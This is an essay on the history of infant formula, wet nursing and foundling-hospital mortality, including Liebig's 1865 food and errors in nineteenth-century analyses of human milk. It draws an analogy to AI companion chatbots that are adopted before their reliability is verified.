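# Infant formula before its safety was established, and what it suggests about replacing human carers with AI

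## The comparison and the background it needs

Infant formula is a manufactured food meant to replace human milk wholly or partly. The German chemist Justus von Liebig patented the first one in 1865, and by 1883 parents could choose among at least 27 patented brands, according to *Globalization, first-foods systems transformations and corporate power* (Baker, Russ and colleagues, 2021). At the time, chemists' estimates of the protein in human milk still differed by a factor of three. The germ theory of disease was new, and nobody knew about vitamins. Infant mortality, the share of infants who die before their first birthday, was high in the industrial towns, and bottle-fed infants died much more often than breastfed infants.

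Companies now sell AI systems that do some of the work of human carers, including companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, comfort or emotional support. *Social Snacks* (Ye, 2026) compares these chatbots to snacks and "diet" products, which are pleasant in the moment but poor as a staple. Formula is a harsher comparison because many infants had nothing else to live on.

The strongest version of the argument is that manufacturers replaced a human service with a product that lacked verified reliability. Verified reliability means evidence, gathered before wide use, that a substitute's failures stay within accepted limits for frequency and severity. Infants died, and doctors took decades to work out why. Meanwhile, the fallback, the human service that people can return to if the substitute fails, was declining. A mother who gives her baby supplementary bottles produces less milk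 herself, and Mepham (1993) notes in *"Humanizing" Milk* that doctors of the period hardly understood this effect. The pattern may now be repeating with AI systems, as people come to depend on them before anyone has measured how they fail.

Infant formula replaced a mother's own milk, or older mixtures that were frequently worse than formula, far more often than it replaced a wet nurse. Wet nurses served mainly wealthy families and foundling hospitals, so the comparison should not treat them as the main human service that formula replaced.

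### Three ways to feed an infant

Before 1865, people fed infants in one of three ways. Most often, the mother breastfed. Some families instead hired a wet nurse, a woman paid to breastfeed another woman's child, who worked in the family's house or her own. Relatives and enslaved women did the same work without pay. The third way was hand-feeding, or dry nursing, which meant giving the infant animal milk, gruel or pap by spoon, cup or bottle. According to a history in Contemporary Pediatrics, pap was boiled milk or water thickened with baked wheat flour and sometimes egg yolk.

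In practice the methods overlapped. Reid (2017), in *Infant feeding and child health and survival in Derbyshire*, counts infants as breastfed only if they had nothing but breast milk, as hand-fed only if they had no breast milk, and as mixed otherwise. Earlier surveys defined these groups differently or vaguely.

*Determinants of Early Neonatal Weight Loss in Historical Swiss Maternity Hospital Records* explains that "artificial feeding" in early twentieth-century records usually means cow's milk, often diluted, and only sometimes a commercial product. A death rate for "artificially fed" infants in 1900 therefore mostly reflects deaths among infants fed cow's milk and pap, and is weak evidence about any particular brand.

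### What formula replaced

In England, private wet-nursing had largely faded before formula was sold. Davenport (2019), in *Infant-feeding practices and infant survival by familial wealth in London, 1752–1812*, reconstructed families in one large Westminster parish from its baptism and burial records. Breastfeeding tends to delay the next conception, so short gaps between births suggest that the mother was not nursing. Between 1752 and 1774, the gaps in poor families were close to the national average, while those in wealthier families were much shorter. Many infants of the wealthier families were also missing from the parish, which fits with parents sending them to nurses in the country. Both patterns weakened between 1775 and 1812 as wealthier mothers began to nurse their own children. The evidence is indirect, but it agrees with evidence from diaries, letters and rural burial registers.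 Baker and colleagues write that wet-nursing "quickly declined" as branded foods multiplied, which for England places the decline about a century too late.

Foundling hospitals, which took in abandoned children, were the other main employers of nurses. The London Foundling Hospital had 422 children with country nurses in 1756 and 5,814 in 1760, after four years of having to accept every baby brought to it, according to Coram Story's *Nurses and Inspectors at the Foundling Hospital*.

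In France, by contrast, wet nursing was common. Towards the end of the eighteenth century, roughly 20,000 babies were born in Paris each year, and almost half went to rural wet nurses through a network supervised by the government, according to a history textbook from Macmillan. Another 20 to 25 percent went to nurses in the city, and a similar share went to foundling hospitals, which sent them on to the countryside. Perhaps one in ten stayed at home with a mother or a live-in nurse. The practice lasted into the nineteenth century, when the French employed more wet nurses than any other nation, in all but the very lowest class, according to the University of Virginia's Claude Moore Health Sciences Library. If bottle-feeding replaced wet nurses on a large scale anywhere, it was in France.

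In the United States, artificial feeding clearly replaced breastfeeding by mothers. Greer and Apple (1991), in *Physicians, Formula Companies, and Advertising*, write that the vast majority of American babies had human milk in the 1870s. In 1892 the Pittsburgh doctor Charles Shaw, in *The Artificial Feeding of Infants*, cited estimates that 10 to 20 percent of infants in large cities lived on artificial food alone, with more of them in the higher classes, but he admitted that these estimates rested on individual observation. Jacqueline Wolf, in *Selected abstracts from the Breastfeeding and Feminism International Conference 2016*, reports that by 1908 visiting nurses in Chicago found only 39 percent of newborns exclusively breastfed within a week of birth, and that mothers of every class were supplementing or replacing their milk with cow's milk. This is compatible with the view of Fomon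 (2001), in *Infant Feeding in the 20th Century*, that most American infants of the period were still breastfed, since many of them were also bottle-fed.

British mothers changed more slowly. *Improper Foods as a Factor in Infantile Mortality* (Divine, 1906) reports a house-to-house census of 608 infants under one year old in Brighton in 1903 and 1904, in which 62.8 percent were only breastfed and 24 percent were only hand-fed. In Derbyshire between 1917 and 1922, Reid found that about 86 percent of infants were exclusively breastfed at one month and 53 percent at six months.

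Some mothers stopped breastfeeding because of paid work. Witnesses told the Factory Commission of 1833 that some married cotton workers were back at the mill nine days after giving birth. In Lancashire such a mother would leave her baby with a child-minder from about half past five in the morning. Mepham reports that the child-minder usually fed the baby bread and water sweetened with sugar, or oatmeal or sago. A branded food containing milk could well have been an improvement for that child. But the early brands cost more than cow's milk and sold modestly, mostly to the wealthy, whose infants were also the most likely to have had a decent alternative. So we can't judge how much harm formula did from its faults alone, because a food that was poor compared with a healthy mother's milk might still have been the best available to a mill-worker's baby.

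### From Liebig's food to the present

Liebig's food was a mixture of cow's milk, wheat flour, malt flour and potassium bicarbonate. Some histories date it slightly earlier than 1865; *Enteral Infant Formulas* (Martínez-Vázquez, Martínez-Vargas et al., 2025) gives 1864. Henri Nestlé founded a company in Switzerland in 1867 and opened its first plant a year later. By 1873 the firm was selling its milk food in the United States and 16 other countries. Nestlé's product needed only water, but the powder Liebig's company sold in America had to be added to heated cow's milk.

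Patent foods were branded infant foods sold directly to the public. Many were mostly flour, starch or malt, so they had too much carbohydrate and too little fat. They became widely available after 1887, when a malted milk powder came on the market.

Many doctors disliked patent foods and preferred humanised milk, which is cow's milk altered to resemble human milk. The Harvard paediatrician Thomas Morgan Rotch developed a system for altering it called the percentage method, which was popular from about 1890 to 1915. Rotch prescribed exact proportions of fat, protein and sugar for each infant and believed that a change of 0.1 percent could matter. The word "formula" comes from this work, according to First Steps Nutrition Trust's *A brief history of infant milks*. One enthusiast produced 579 formulas. By 1910 a growing number of studies had shown that the method was inadequate, and busy doctors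 were tiring of the arithmetic.

Evaporated milk replaced it. This is heat-sterilised cow's milk with about 60 percent of the water removed, and parents mixed it at home with water and corn syrup or sugar. In 1929 W. M. Marriott of Washington University in St Louis published a controlled comparison of infants fed evaporated milk, human milk and bottled cow's milk, and found that the evaporated-milk group grew as well as the others. Evaporated milk dominated American infant feeding by 1935, and about 80 percent of bottle-fed American infants were still fed on it in 1960.

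Ready-made commercial formulas such as SMA and Similac had been on sale since the 1910s and 1920s, but their use began to spread only in the 1950s. By the mid-1970s they had almost entirely replaced evaporated milk, and the share of American women who breastfed their newborns had fallen to a record low of 25 percent. In 1980 the United States passed its first law on the nutrients in formula, after two products had made infants ill, and in 1981 the World Health Organization adopted a code on marketing formula. Breastfeeding recovered in many rich countries, but world formula sales still grew from about $1.5 billion in 1978 to $55.6 billion in 2019, according to Baker and colleagues.

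### What "safe" can mean for a formula

A formula can be safe in its composition, its freedom from contamination, or its long-run outcomes, and safety in one respect does not guarantee safety in the others.

Adequate composition means that the food contains what an infant needs, in amounts it can digest. For much of the nineteenth century no maker could be sure of this, because the published figures for human milk were unreliable. In 1838 the German chemist Johann Franz Simon reported 3.43 grams of protein per 100 grams of milk. Mepham gives the current figure as 1.3 grams, so a maker who copied Simon would have used more than twice the right amount. Some chemists had published nearly correct values by the early 1840s, but Simon dismissed their methods, and reported values fell to the right level only gradually over the next four decades. Mepham suspects that chemists chose results fairly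 close to the accepted ones. Vitamins were a worse problem, because they had not yet been discovered and no analysis could show that they were missing.

Contamination is a different kind of fault, because a tin made to the right recipe can still carry bacteria, a toxin or an adulterant. Manufacturers look for contamination by batch testing, which means testing samples from one production run to decide whether the whole run may be sold. Formula from a clean tin can still become dangerous if the water or the teat is dirty. Removing contamination can also make the composition worse. Pasteurising milk protected children from infection but left it short of vitamin C, so doctors added orange juice to prevent scurvy.

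Parents care about good outcomes, which are the hardest thing to establish. Mepham says the proper test is whether infants on the food survive and prosper as well as breastfed infants in otherwise identical circumstances. Some people saw early that chemistry could not settle this. A reviewer for *New Appliances and Things Medical* (1904) examined a humanised milk from Battersea and agreed that it was chemically close to human milk, but declined to accept "without farther evidence" that it would act the same way in an infant's body. Most advertising relied on weaker support. *A Substitute for Human Milk*, a notice from 1866, describes an American product whose makers had testimonials from doctors, some of whom had used it in their own families.

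Breastfed and artificially fed infants rarely live in otherwise identical circumstances, so comparisons between them are subject to confounding, meaning that some other difference between the groups may explain their different results. In London between 1905 and 1919, infant mortality was lowest in boroughs such as Hampstead and Lewisham, where artificial feeding was most common. Those boroughs were also privileged, with better education, medical care and surroundings, so their low mortality does not show that artificial feeding saved lives. When poor or sick mothers are the ones who stop nursing, confounding can instead make artificial feeding look more harmful than it is. Confounding still complicates research on the long-term health of formula-fed children.

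Greer and Apple judge that by the 1930s American parents could buy artificial foods with appropriate nutrients and no dangerous bacteria. That was about 65 years after Liebig's patent. Their judgement covers only composition and contamination. Marriott's comparison measured growth, a much narrower measure than health in later life.

### Four questions for each case

The history of formula contains several separate failures with different causes, and the same four questions help to tell them apart.

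1. What did makers and doctors know before families adopted the product?
2. What could they have tested with the means of the day? No one in 1865 could have measured vitamin C. Anyone with scales and a notebook could have weighed infants and counted deaths.
3. What revealed the harm, and how long did that take?
4. What would the infants, or the users, have had otherwise?

The second question distinguishes ignorance from neglect. The fourth is the easiest to forget, and its answer can differ between families, as it did between those in Hampstead and those in the Lancashire mill towns.

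### When one case is a precedent for another

Calling formula a precedent for AI is an analogical argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines this as reasoning from accepted similarities between two systems to the conclusion that they share a further one. Such arguments are easy to make because any two things are alike in some respect, so a good one has to meet stricter conditions.

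The comparison first requires that the feature both cases share, wide use before anyone has verified reliability, caused the infant deaths. It caused a death only if a feasible test would have exposed the fault and somebody would have acted on the result. If an infant died because milk went sour in a hot kitchen, a laboratory test of the recipe would not have prevented the death, so the death is poor evidence for testing recipes.

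The comparison also requires that the differences between the cases not cancel the effect. A newborn on formula usually eats nothing else and cannot complain in words, while most adults who talk to a chatbot also know some people, which makes formula look like the more dangerous substitute. Other differences may point the opposite way, so each needs to be weighed separately.

Finally, nobody should pick a case because it ended badly. Formula may look like such a choice, since its early deaths are why it comes to mind as a warning. It helps to include successes from the same history, such as evaporated milk. A controlled comparison came out several years before evaporated milk dominated the market, and the infants in it grew well.

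## Wet nurses: how well they did and how their trade ended

Infants fed by a wet nurse were much more likely to survive than those fed artificially, but less likely than those nursed by their own mothers. In *Infant Food and Infant Feeding*, Everhart (1887) quoted German statistics showing that, of every 1,000 infants, 82 died in the first year if fed by their mothers, 180 if fed by a wet nurse, and 510 if fed artificially. Everhart, a chemist at the University of Texas, went too far in attributing these differences to food alone, because wealth and the mother's health confound the comparison. But doctors also ranked the methods in this order. The French paediatrician Marfan wrote in 1899 that digestive illness was usually slight in infants nursed by their mothers, more stubborn but rarely fatal in those with a wet nurse, and often fatal in those fed artificially.

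On the German figures, a food that replaced a wet nurse had to match a first-year death rate of about 18 percent. French records give one higher figure and one lower. In the eighteenth century the Paris police merged four employment agencies into a municipal Bureau of Wet Nurses. Jacqueline Wolf's encyclopedia entry *Wet-Nursing* reports that 31 percent of the 66,259 infants placed between 1770 and 1776 died in their nurses' care. After the Roussel Law of 1874, which required families to register every infant placed with a paid carer outside the home, the figure was 15.1 percent. Both figures leave out infants who died before they reached a nurse and may include some who died as toddlers, so neither is quite an infant mortality rate.

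### Choosing and supervising a nurse

*The wet nurses of the Hospital Real of Santiago de Compostela* (Campos Villar and Pego Pérez, 2024) describes the traditional requirements for a wet nurse. She had to be young and married, with at least two children. A medical examiner inspected her breasts and checked her for venereal disease. Her parish priest certified her morals and afterwards checked on the child.

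The London doctor C. H. F. Routh drew up a longer list of requirements, which an American reviewer set out in *Infant Feeding, and Its Influence on Life* (1861). Routh wanted a woman between about 25 and 30 who had given birth at about the same time as the mother and had no family history of consumption, cancer or insanity. He also preferred brunettes, believing their milk was richer, but the reviewer had found good milk in healthy women of every type. Chemical analysis helped little, because milk varied so much among healthy women that there was often "no better method of testing it than trial with the child".

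Examining the nurse's own baby was a better check. Eric Pritchard, a London doctor, recommended it as a "physiological test" of her milk, according to Rowold (2019), in *Other Mothers' Milk*. If the baby was thriving, the nurse had already kept one infant alive. One baby is a tiny sample, but the test measured the outcome that parents cared about.

Supervising nurses after hiring was harder, especially when the infant went to live with the nurse. According to Coram Story, the London Foundling Hospital asked for references and had inspectors who visited nurses and reported to its governors. In Paris, poor parents often fell behind on wages and their infants suffered, so the bureau paid nurses in advance and collected the money from the fathers. Wolf judges that the bureau's 31 percent was considerably better than what came before. The further fall to 15.1 percent under the Roussel Law may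 owe something to registration, but other things also changed in the century between the two figures.

### How the service failed

The most common failure was too little milk. At the Dublin Foundling Hospital, one woman often breastfed two infants and sometimes five, and 37 percent of the children admitted died within two weeks. In Madrid, one woman often breastfed three. These cases come from *An Historical Account of the Statistics and the Moral Condition of Foundlings* (1842), an unsigned article in the British and Foreign Medical Review that discussed several French books.

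Placing the child in the country solved the crowding but made cheating easy. The women who offered to nurse foundlings were mostly the poorest in their district. Some fed both the foundling and their own baby, and neither got enough. Others took the hospital's money for breastfeeding but hand-fed the foundling and breastfed their own child. Wealth did not protect families from such problems. In the Westminster parish that Davenport studied, infant mortality in the mid-eighteenth century was higher among richer families, who used wet nurses most, than among poorer ones.

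Syphilis was the danger of wet-nursing that people feared most. *On Acquired Syphilis* (Wilson, 1871) recounts that the French specialist Philippe Ricord thought a nurse could infect a child through her milk, while the English doctor William Acton denied it. Both men denied that an infected child could infect a healthy nurse, although other doctors had published cases of this. The disease was rarer among foundlings than the alarm suggested. Inspectors found it in 1 child in 29 at Dublin in 1799, and in no more than 1 in 17 in France in 1821. Some hospitals nevertheless stopped using wet nurses, for fear that the infants would infect them. This exposed every infant to the dangers of hand-feeding, although few had syphilis.

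### The nurse's own baby

A wet nurse had milk because she had recently had a child, and if she moved into her employer's house, that child usually could not come with her. In eighteenth-century France, according to Macmillan, the child usually went to another, cheaper nurse. In nineteenth-century American cities, many of these babies went to foundling homes that fed them artificially, and Wolf puts their death rate above 90 percent. A New York charity, the Nursery and Child's Hospital, opened in 1854 to look after them. It also placed their mothers in private employment, and the historian Lara Vapnek, quoted in Bunk's *Empathy in the Archive*, says that many of the babies did not survive the separation.

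Everhart's German rates allow a rough estimate of how this changed the total number of deaths. Suppose one infant's mother cannot nurse and another's is poor but has plenty of milk. If the first infant is hand-fed and the second is nursed by its own mother, the expected number of deaths is 0.51 + 0.08 = 0.59. If the poor mother becomes a live-in nurse for the first infant and her own is hand-fed, the expected number is 0.18 + 0.51 = 0.69. Replacing the 0.51 in the second sum with the American foundling-home rate raises the total above 1.08. With either rate, hiring the nurse makes the employer's baby much more likely to survive but increases the expected number of deaths among the two babies.

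The calculation is crude, and it does not apply to a nurse whose own child had already died or been weaned. But it makes sense of two statements that seem to conflict. In a companion entry to Wolf's, the historian Janet Golden writes that wet-nursing offers the best chance of survival to an infant whose mother cannot or will not breastfeed it. Wolf writes that the custom likely killed many more infants than it saved. Golden is considering the infant who gets the nurse, while Wolf also counts the nurse's own child and the many infants whose mothers could have nursed them.

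### What the foundling hospitals recorded

French foundling hospitals, or hospices, admitted about 33,600 children a year between 1824 and 1833, and nearly 60 percent of them died within a year of birth. Different hospices fed infants differently and all of them kept registers, so French writers could compare the results. The article of 1842 reports two such comparisons. The first is by the doctor Villermé:

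| Hospice | Feeding | Stay in the hospice | First-year deaths per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | All at the breast | Usually one or two days, a week at most | 33.7 |
| Paris | Mostly at the breast | Much longer | 50.3 |
| Rheims | All by hand | Usually one or two days, a week at most | 63.9 |

A priest, the Abbé Gaillard, made the second comparison. At Parthenay, in western France, 54 of 153 foundlings (35 percent) died before the age of one. At a hospice that Gaillard called only "X", where the staff hand-fed every infant for fear of syphilis, 197 of 244 (81 percent) died. He was satisfied that X looked after its children as carefully and supervised its nurses as strictly as Parthenay did.

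Length of stay explains part of the first comparison. Fatal diseases, including thrush and a hardening of the tissue under the skin, were present in the hospice wards, and the longer infants stayed, the more often they caught them. Paris kept its infants longest, so its middle position in the table may be due as much to the wards as to the milk. But Lyon and Rheims sent their infants away equally fast, and their rates still differ by 30 percentage points. Those infants spent most of the year in foster homes, and the families who took the Rheims children presumably kept feeding them by hand.

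The babies' health on arrival is a more serious problem. Lyon's hospice took some babies from a maternity ward and others through a *tour*, a cradle in the wall where people could leave a child unseen. The death rate was nearly three times as high among the maternity babies (one in eight) as among those from the *tour* (one in 23), who had often already survived two or three days and whose mothers were less poor. For London, Coram Story's *Illegitimacy, mortality and the Foundling Hospital* gives a death rate of 61 percent for 1741 to 1760, but 81 percent for the years of open admission after 1756, when many children arrived dying. The rush to hire extra nurses may also have made the nursing worse. If Rheims took in sicker babies than Lyon, that alone could explain a good part of the gap, but the article has no information on this.

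Poverty probably had the opposite effect, because families who took in a breastfed foundling were among the poorest in the district, whereas a hand-fed child could go to a more comfortable home, sometimes to a childless couple who adopted it. That should have helped the Rheims infants, but they still did worse. However, conditions in the town may have put them at a disadvantage. In *The Nursling*, the French obstetrician Pierre Budin gives a death rate of 56 percent for infants at Rheims as late as 1886.

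The difference between these two hospices is 45 percentage points, with a standard error under 5, so the reviewer's complaint that Gaillard's tables often used numbers too small to carry much weight doesn't apply here. A more serious problem is how Gaillard found his case. He noticed that X had an enormous death rate and looked for the reason, and people connected with the hospice told him it was the feeding. An investigator who starts with the worst hospice he knows will tend to exaggerate whatever cause he settles on. Gaillard adds that the staff had tried every other remedy without success, but he gives no figures for X with wet nurses.

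In Lyon, the share of infants who died in their first year fell from about half in 1820, before the managers' reform, to no more than 30 percent by the late 1830s. But the reform introduced both breastfeeding for all and very short stays, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall.

Routh argued in 1860 that people had overrated the effect of lacking breast milk. He blamed most foundling deaths on foul hospital air and contagion, and calculated that lack of breast milk added only 3.4 percentage points to mortality. His argument about contagion was stronger than this calculation, which relied on the London death registers for 1849 to 1854. The registers attributed 15,241 deaths to want of breast milk among 473,865 births, or 3.2 percent. But most of those infants presumably had breast milk, so the deaths should be divided by the number who did not. If one London infant in ten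 lacked it, the same deaths would come to 32 per 100 among those infants, the group to which all the foundlings in a hospice like Rheims belonged.

Together, the comparisons leave little doubt that hand-feeding killed infants, but how many it killed is much less certain. The death rate at Rheims was 1.9 times that at Lyon, and the rate at X was 2.3 times that at Parthenay. Both ratios are probably higher than the food alone would have produced.

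All of this was in print before anyone could buy a manufactured formula. In the eighteenth century Sir Hans Sloane, physician to George II, advocated breastfeeding, and Coram Story's *Health of the Foundling pupils* gives his advice as the probable reason the London Foundling Hospital sent infants to country nurses. The French comparisons reached English-speaking doctors in 1842. The full title of Routh's 1858 paper, *On the mortality of infants in foundling institutions*, names the absence of breast milk as an influence on those deaths. A maker with a new infant food in the 1860s therefore knew, or could easily have learned, that the existing substitutes were deadly. The French had also shown how to test whether a new one was better. A large hospice could have given the food to every second infant it admitted and counted the deaths after a year.

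### Why the trade ended

The trade declined at different times in different countries, which helps to identify the causes. It faded earliest in England but never quite disappeared there. According to Rowold, Queen Charlotte's, a London maternity hospital, was still helping wealthy families find wet nurses at the end of the First World War. In the United States the trade faded slowly and was over by the 1920s. In France it stayed large until 1914, with about 80,000 infants a year going to nurses, and then collapsed. *Selling Mothers' Milk* (1982), George Sussman's history of the French trade and one of Wolf's sources, ends in 1914.

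Distrust of wet nurses had never stopped the trade before, though contemporaries would have given it as the first reason for the trade's end. Doctors in eighteenth-century Hamburg united in condemning wet nurses, and the city of 90,000 people went on housing almost 5,000 of them. American employers and doctors described wet nurses as dirty, unruly and immoral. In England around 1900, some doctors still held that an unmarried mother might carry a hereditary taint that would spoil her milk. *It's more than milk, it's mental health* adds that British journalists had publicised the deaths of wet-nursed infants and reports of nurses abandoning their own babies.

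Cost and scarcity limited the trade but did not end it. A live-in nurse was an extra servant who could feed one or two babies, and many employers dismissed her after a few months because they believed her milk deteriorated. The New Republic's *Bring Back the Wet Nurse!* quotes an American magazine of 1886 on the search for a nurse: "The supply is in no way proportioned to the demand." Golden mentions that women were also finding more work outside domestic service. Such a shortage gives families a strong reason to accept a substitute as soon as they trust one.

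Safer cow's milk is the explanation for the end of wet-nursing that best fits the dates, at least in America and France. Wolf finds that American wet-nursing declined as artificial food became safer, and that laws on the production and sale of cow's milk were instrumental in ending it. In France, the war cut city families off from rural nurses, and the families discovered that canned and pasteurised milk now worked tolerably well. More French mothers also breastfed their own infants, because fewer went out to work after the war and a new law paid working women 15 francs a month if they breastfed for a year.

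Golden gives commercial formula more of the credit for ending the trade. Formula surely helped, but cow's milk was a much more common substitute. Some families switched before the milk was safe. Wolf notes that many upper-class American women in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries left all infant care to servants, which ruled out breastfeeding. These households still paid a woman to look after the baby, but she no longer needed to have milk.

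The Infants' Hospital in London opened in 1903 to treat nutritional disorders, and its senior physician, Ralph Vincent, refused to use wet nurses even for very sick babies. He followed Rotch's percentage method and accepted that breast milk was clean, but objected that it varied and that nobody could adjust it as they could cow's milk. By the 1920s this view was out of date. Studies had linked bottle-feeding to higher infant mortality, especially from diarrhoea, and hospital doctors wanted human milk again, but hardly anyone in England was left to supply it.

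### Donor milk and the missing fallback

Most English and American families lost little when wet nurses disappeared, because they could never have hired one. The loss harmed premature or sick infants who could not digest anything but breast milk. English doctors in the early twentieth century occasionally sent parents to France to look for a wet nurse. Rowold describes a Derbyshire baby in 1928 who stopped breastfeeding at one month and did badly on one food after another. The local medical officer found a wet nurse, and by five months the child could take dried milk. A 1929 textbook called wet-nursing at times "the only method of successfully rearing a weakly infant". These are doctors' impressions, not controlled comparisons, but the doctors had usually tried the alternatives first.

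Hospitals revived wet nursing in a different form. In 1922 the Manchester Babies' Hospital began to employ mothers who lived there and expressed their milk by hand or with an electric pump. Staff tested the milk in a laboratory and shared it among the sickest infants. Catherine Chisholm, the hospital's founder, insisted that these women keep their own babies with them, although they could breastfeed them only three times a day. Budin's research in Paris had already shown that a well-fed woman could produce far more milk than one infant needed. The arrangement thus removed much of the harm that the private trade had done to nurses' children.

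American cities had acted earlier, and by 1929 at least twenty of them had stations that supplied human milk. In Chicago, women scrubbed their hands and breasts, put on masks and long white uniforms, and sat in silence around a table while they gave milk. Health officials took throat cultures and tested their blood for venereal disease, according to Hammer & Hope. The work was poorly regarded, and during the Great Depression a group of Black wet nurses held a strike at City Hall, according to a book excerpt in Bunk.

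Recruitment was the main problem in England too. Manchester struggled to find resident mothers in the 1930s and could find none once the Second World War began, so in 1940 it started collecting milk from women in their own homes. Queen Charlotte's had opened the first large British milk bureau in 1939. Doctors supported the bureau by citing the premature quadruplets born at St Neots in 1935, who all survived on breast milk sent from London twice a day.

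Donor milk banks provided human milk, as wet nurses had, but with better quality checks and without taking a mother from her own child. They did not replace the care of a nurse who fed and looked after a healthy infant for months. Their supply is also limited because it relies on breastfeeding mothers who have milk to spare.

Elsewhere, wet-nursing has revived or declined for local reasons. South African mothers and nurses interviewed for *Acceptability of donated breast milk in a resource limited South African setting* said that HIV had made the old custom of feeding another woman's baby unacceptable, and one nurse thought donor milk an ideal replacement. *Breastfeeding support through wet nursing during nutritional emergency* describes how health workers in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh matched infants with wet nurses, more than half of them relatives, and then visited each nurse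 daily or weekly. Just over half of the infants had no mother, and the rest had mothers who could not breastfeed. This was possible because the camps still had plenty of women with milk.

In rich countries the mother's own milk is a much larger reserve than any milk bank. When the United States ran short of formula in 2022, the rate of exclusive breastfeeding among two-month-olds rose by 35 percent, according to a study cited in *The economic history of caring labour* (Henderson and Humphries, 2025). But a family whose baby had been bottle-fed for several months could not easily return to breastfeeding, because the mother's milk would have dried up.

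## Liebig's infant food and its test on four newborns, 1865–1867

In 1864, Justus von Liebig's daughter Johanna did not have enough milk for her daughter Carolina, so he set out to use chemistry to make a substitute. Liebig was probably the most famous chemist alive, known for faster methods of analysis, artificial fertiliser and a meat extract that carried his name. In *A Deadly Soup for Babies*, Kean (2024) describes how he put the recipe in the public domain and gave certain pharmacists free licences to use his name and portrait. He took no royalties, but the publicity helped to sell his meat extract.

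### The design

Liebig divided the substances in food into two kinds. "Plastic" substances contain nitrogen, and he believed the body makes blood and tissue from them. "Respiratory" substances, such as fat, sugar and starch, contain no nitrogen, and he believed the body burns them for heat. In *Chemische Briefe*, his letters on chemistry for general readers, he wrote that every animal's food contains some of both. In milk, the respiratory substances are butterfat and milk sugar.

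He also believed that plant and animal proteins were the same substances. In 1842 he wrote that casein is the only nitrogenous constituent of milk, and that the main constituent of peas and beans has all the same properties. If that were true, flour could replace some of the protein in milk, and a food would match human milk as long as it had the two kinds of substance in the right proportion.

Liebig calculated that proportion from figures for human milk that the chemist Haidlen had published in 1843, and got 10 parts plastic to 38 parts respiratory. To match this ratio with ordinary ingredients, he mixed ten parts of cow's milk with one of wheat flour and one of malt flour. The wheat flour supplied extra respiratory matter as starch, which is hard for infants to digest. Malt, which is sprouted grain, contains an enzyme that turned the starch into sugar and dextrin before feeding. The French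 chemist Mialhe had suggested this use of malt in 1845. Liebig also added potassium bicarbonate, because the two flours were more acid than human milk.

An English version of the recipe appeared in the Lancet in January 1865, and an American journal reprinted it as *Baron Liebig's Soup for Children* (1865). The cook mixed half an ounce of each flour with seven and a quarter grains of potassium bicarbonate and an ounce of water, then added five ounces of cow's milk and heated the mixture gently. When it thickened, she took it off the fire and stirred it for five minutes, then heated and stirred it again until it was quite fluid, brought it to the boil and strained out the bran. The enzyme works only within a certain temperature range, so if she heated the pan too fast, the baby got boiled starch. Kean adds that many pharmacists got the recipe wrong even after Liebig trained them himself.

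Liebig concluded that the food had "almost exactly the same nutritional value as breastmilk", in Mepham's translation. He had much less evidence from infants than from chemistry. He had fed the soup to two grandchildren, one whose mother could not nurse and another who needed something more concentrated as well as breast milk, and several other families had tried it. All the children reportedly thrived. A leading Munich doctor then persuaded the city's apothecaries to stock the malt and bicarbonate ready mixed. A later, dried version had less milk and some pea flour, which made sense only if peas and milk really contained the same protein.

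### The error in the target

Haidlen had analysed only two samples of human milk and reported them almost as an afterthought in a paper about cow's milk. His figure for protein was more than twice the true one, but close to that of Simon, whose 1842 book had become the standard authority. Mepham collected 24 analyses of human milk published between 1826 and 1902 and listed them by date. The table below gives a selection, in grams per 100 grams of milk, with a column for the sum of the two constituents.

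| Year | Chemist | Protein | Milk sugar | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | Simon | 3.43 | 4.82 | 8.25 |
| 1841 | Quevenne | 1.05 | 7.31 | 8.36 |
| 1843 | Haidlen | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| 1853 | Vernois and Becquerel | 3.92 | 4.36 | 8.28 |
| 1871 | Tidy | 3.5 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 1877 | Christenn | 1.9 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| 1881 | Mendus de Leon | 2.53 | 5.5 | 8.03 |
| 1884 | Meigs | 1.04 | 7.40 | 8.44 |
| Today | | 1.3 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

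From 1843 to 1871, every chemist in Mepham's full list reported a protein level two to three times the true one. The figures then gradually fell, and most from the decade after 1875 were one and a half to two times the true level.

Simon, like Vernois and Becquerel, apparently counted some of the sugar as protein. His total is almost exactly right, but his protein figure is about 2 grams too high and his sugar figure about 2 grams too low. Vernois and Becquerel erred in the same way, by about 2.6 grams. Arthur Meigs, a doctor at a children's hospital in Pennsylvania, offered an explanation in the 1880s. Simon had separated the protein by adding alcohol, which also makes milk sugar come out of solution, so Simon could not tell when the sugar was gone. Meigs instead dissolved the sugar in water and let the protein settle. In 1884 he published a paper titled "Proof that human milk contains only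 about one per cent casein".

A bad method explains Simon's result better than it explains the results of the next forty years, so Mepham suspects that later chemists favoured figures close to those of Simon and of Vernois and Becquerel. Milk varies a good deal between women, so chemists could choose from a range of results, and each slightly lower published figure made it easier for the next chemist to go lower. Meigs came close to accusing his predecessors of dishonesty. Published figures for cow's milk hardly changed in the same period, which supports Mepham's suspicion, because a general fault in technique should have affected both milks. But the evidence is circumstantial, since Mepham relies on the pattern of published values and cites no notebook in which a chemist discarded a low result. Some methods may also have failed only on human milk, which forms a finer curd than cow's milk.

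Liebig had some excuse for his choice, since in 1865 five of the eight analyses in Mepham's list gave high figures for protein. But the other three gave half Haidlen's figure or less, and so large a disagreement called for new measurements. Few people were better placed to make them, because Liebig's own methods had cut some analyses from months to days. He could have tested the milk of a dozen women before publishing. Even without a laboratory, there was evidence in the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1797, which described human milk as very sweet and almost without curd. That description is hard to reconcile with human milk having as much protein as cow's milk.

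Because of this mistake, Liebig was aiming at less than half the right amount of fuel for each gram of protein. Today's figures for human milk are 1.3 grams of protein, 7.0 of sugar and 4.2 of fat. Adding the sugar and fat together gives a ratio of 10 parts plastic to 86 parts respiratory, and the ratio is wider still if fat is given more weight than sugar because it yields more heat.

The wrong figures also made cow's milk and human milk look alike, which removed the main reason to dilute cow's milk for a newborn. Doctors who ignored the chemists gave better advice. In 1848 Thomas Bull advised mothers to use one part cow's milk to two parts water for the first ten days, because cow's milk had too much casein. An English textbook of 1909 put the protein in cow's milk at 4 percent, so Bull's mixture would have contained about 1.3 percent, the modern value for human milk. He seems to have arrived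 at this ratio by trial and error.

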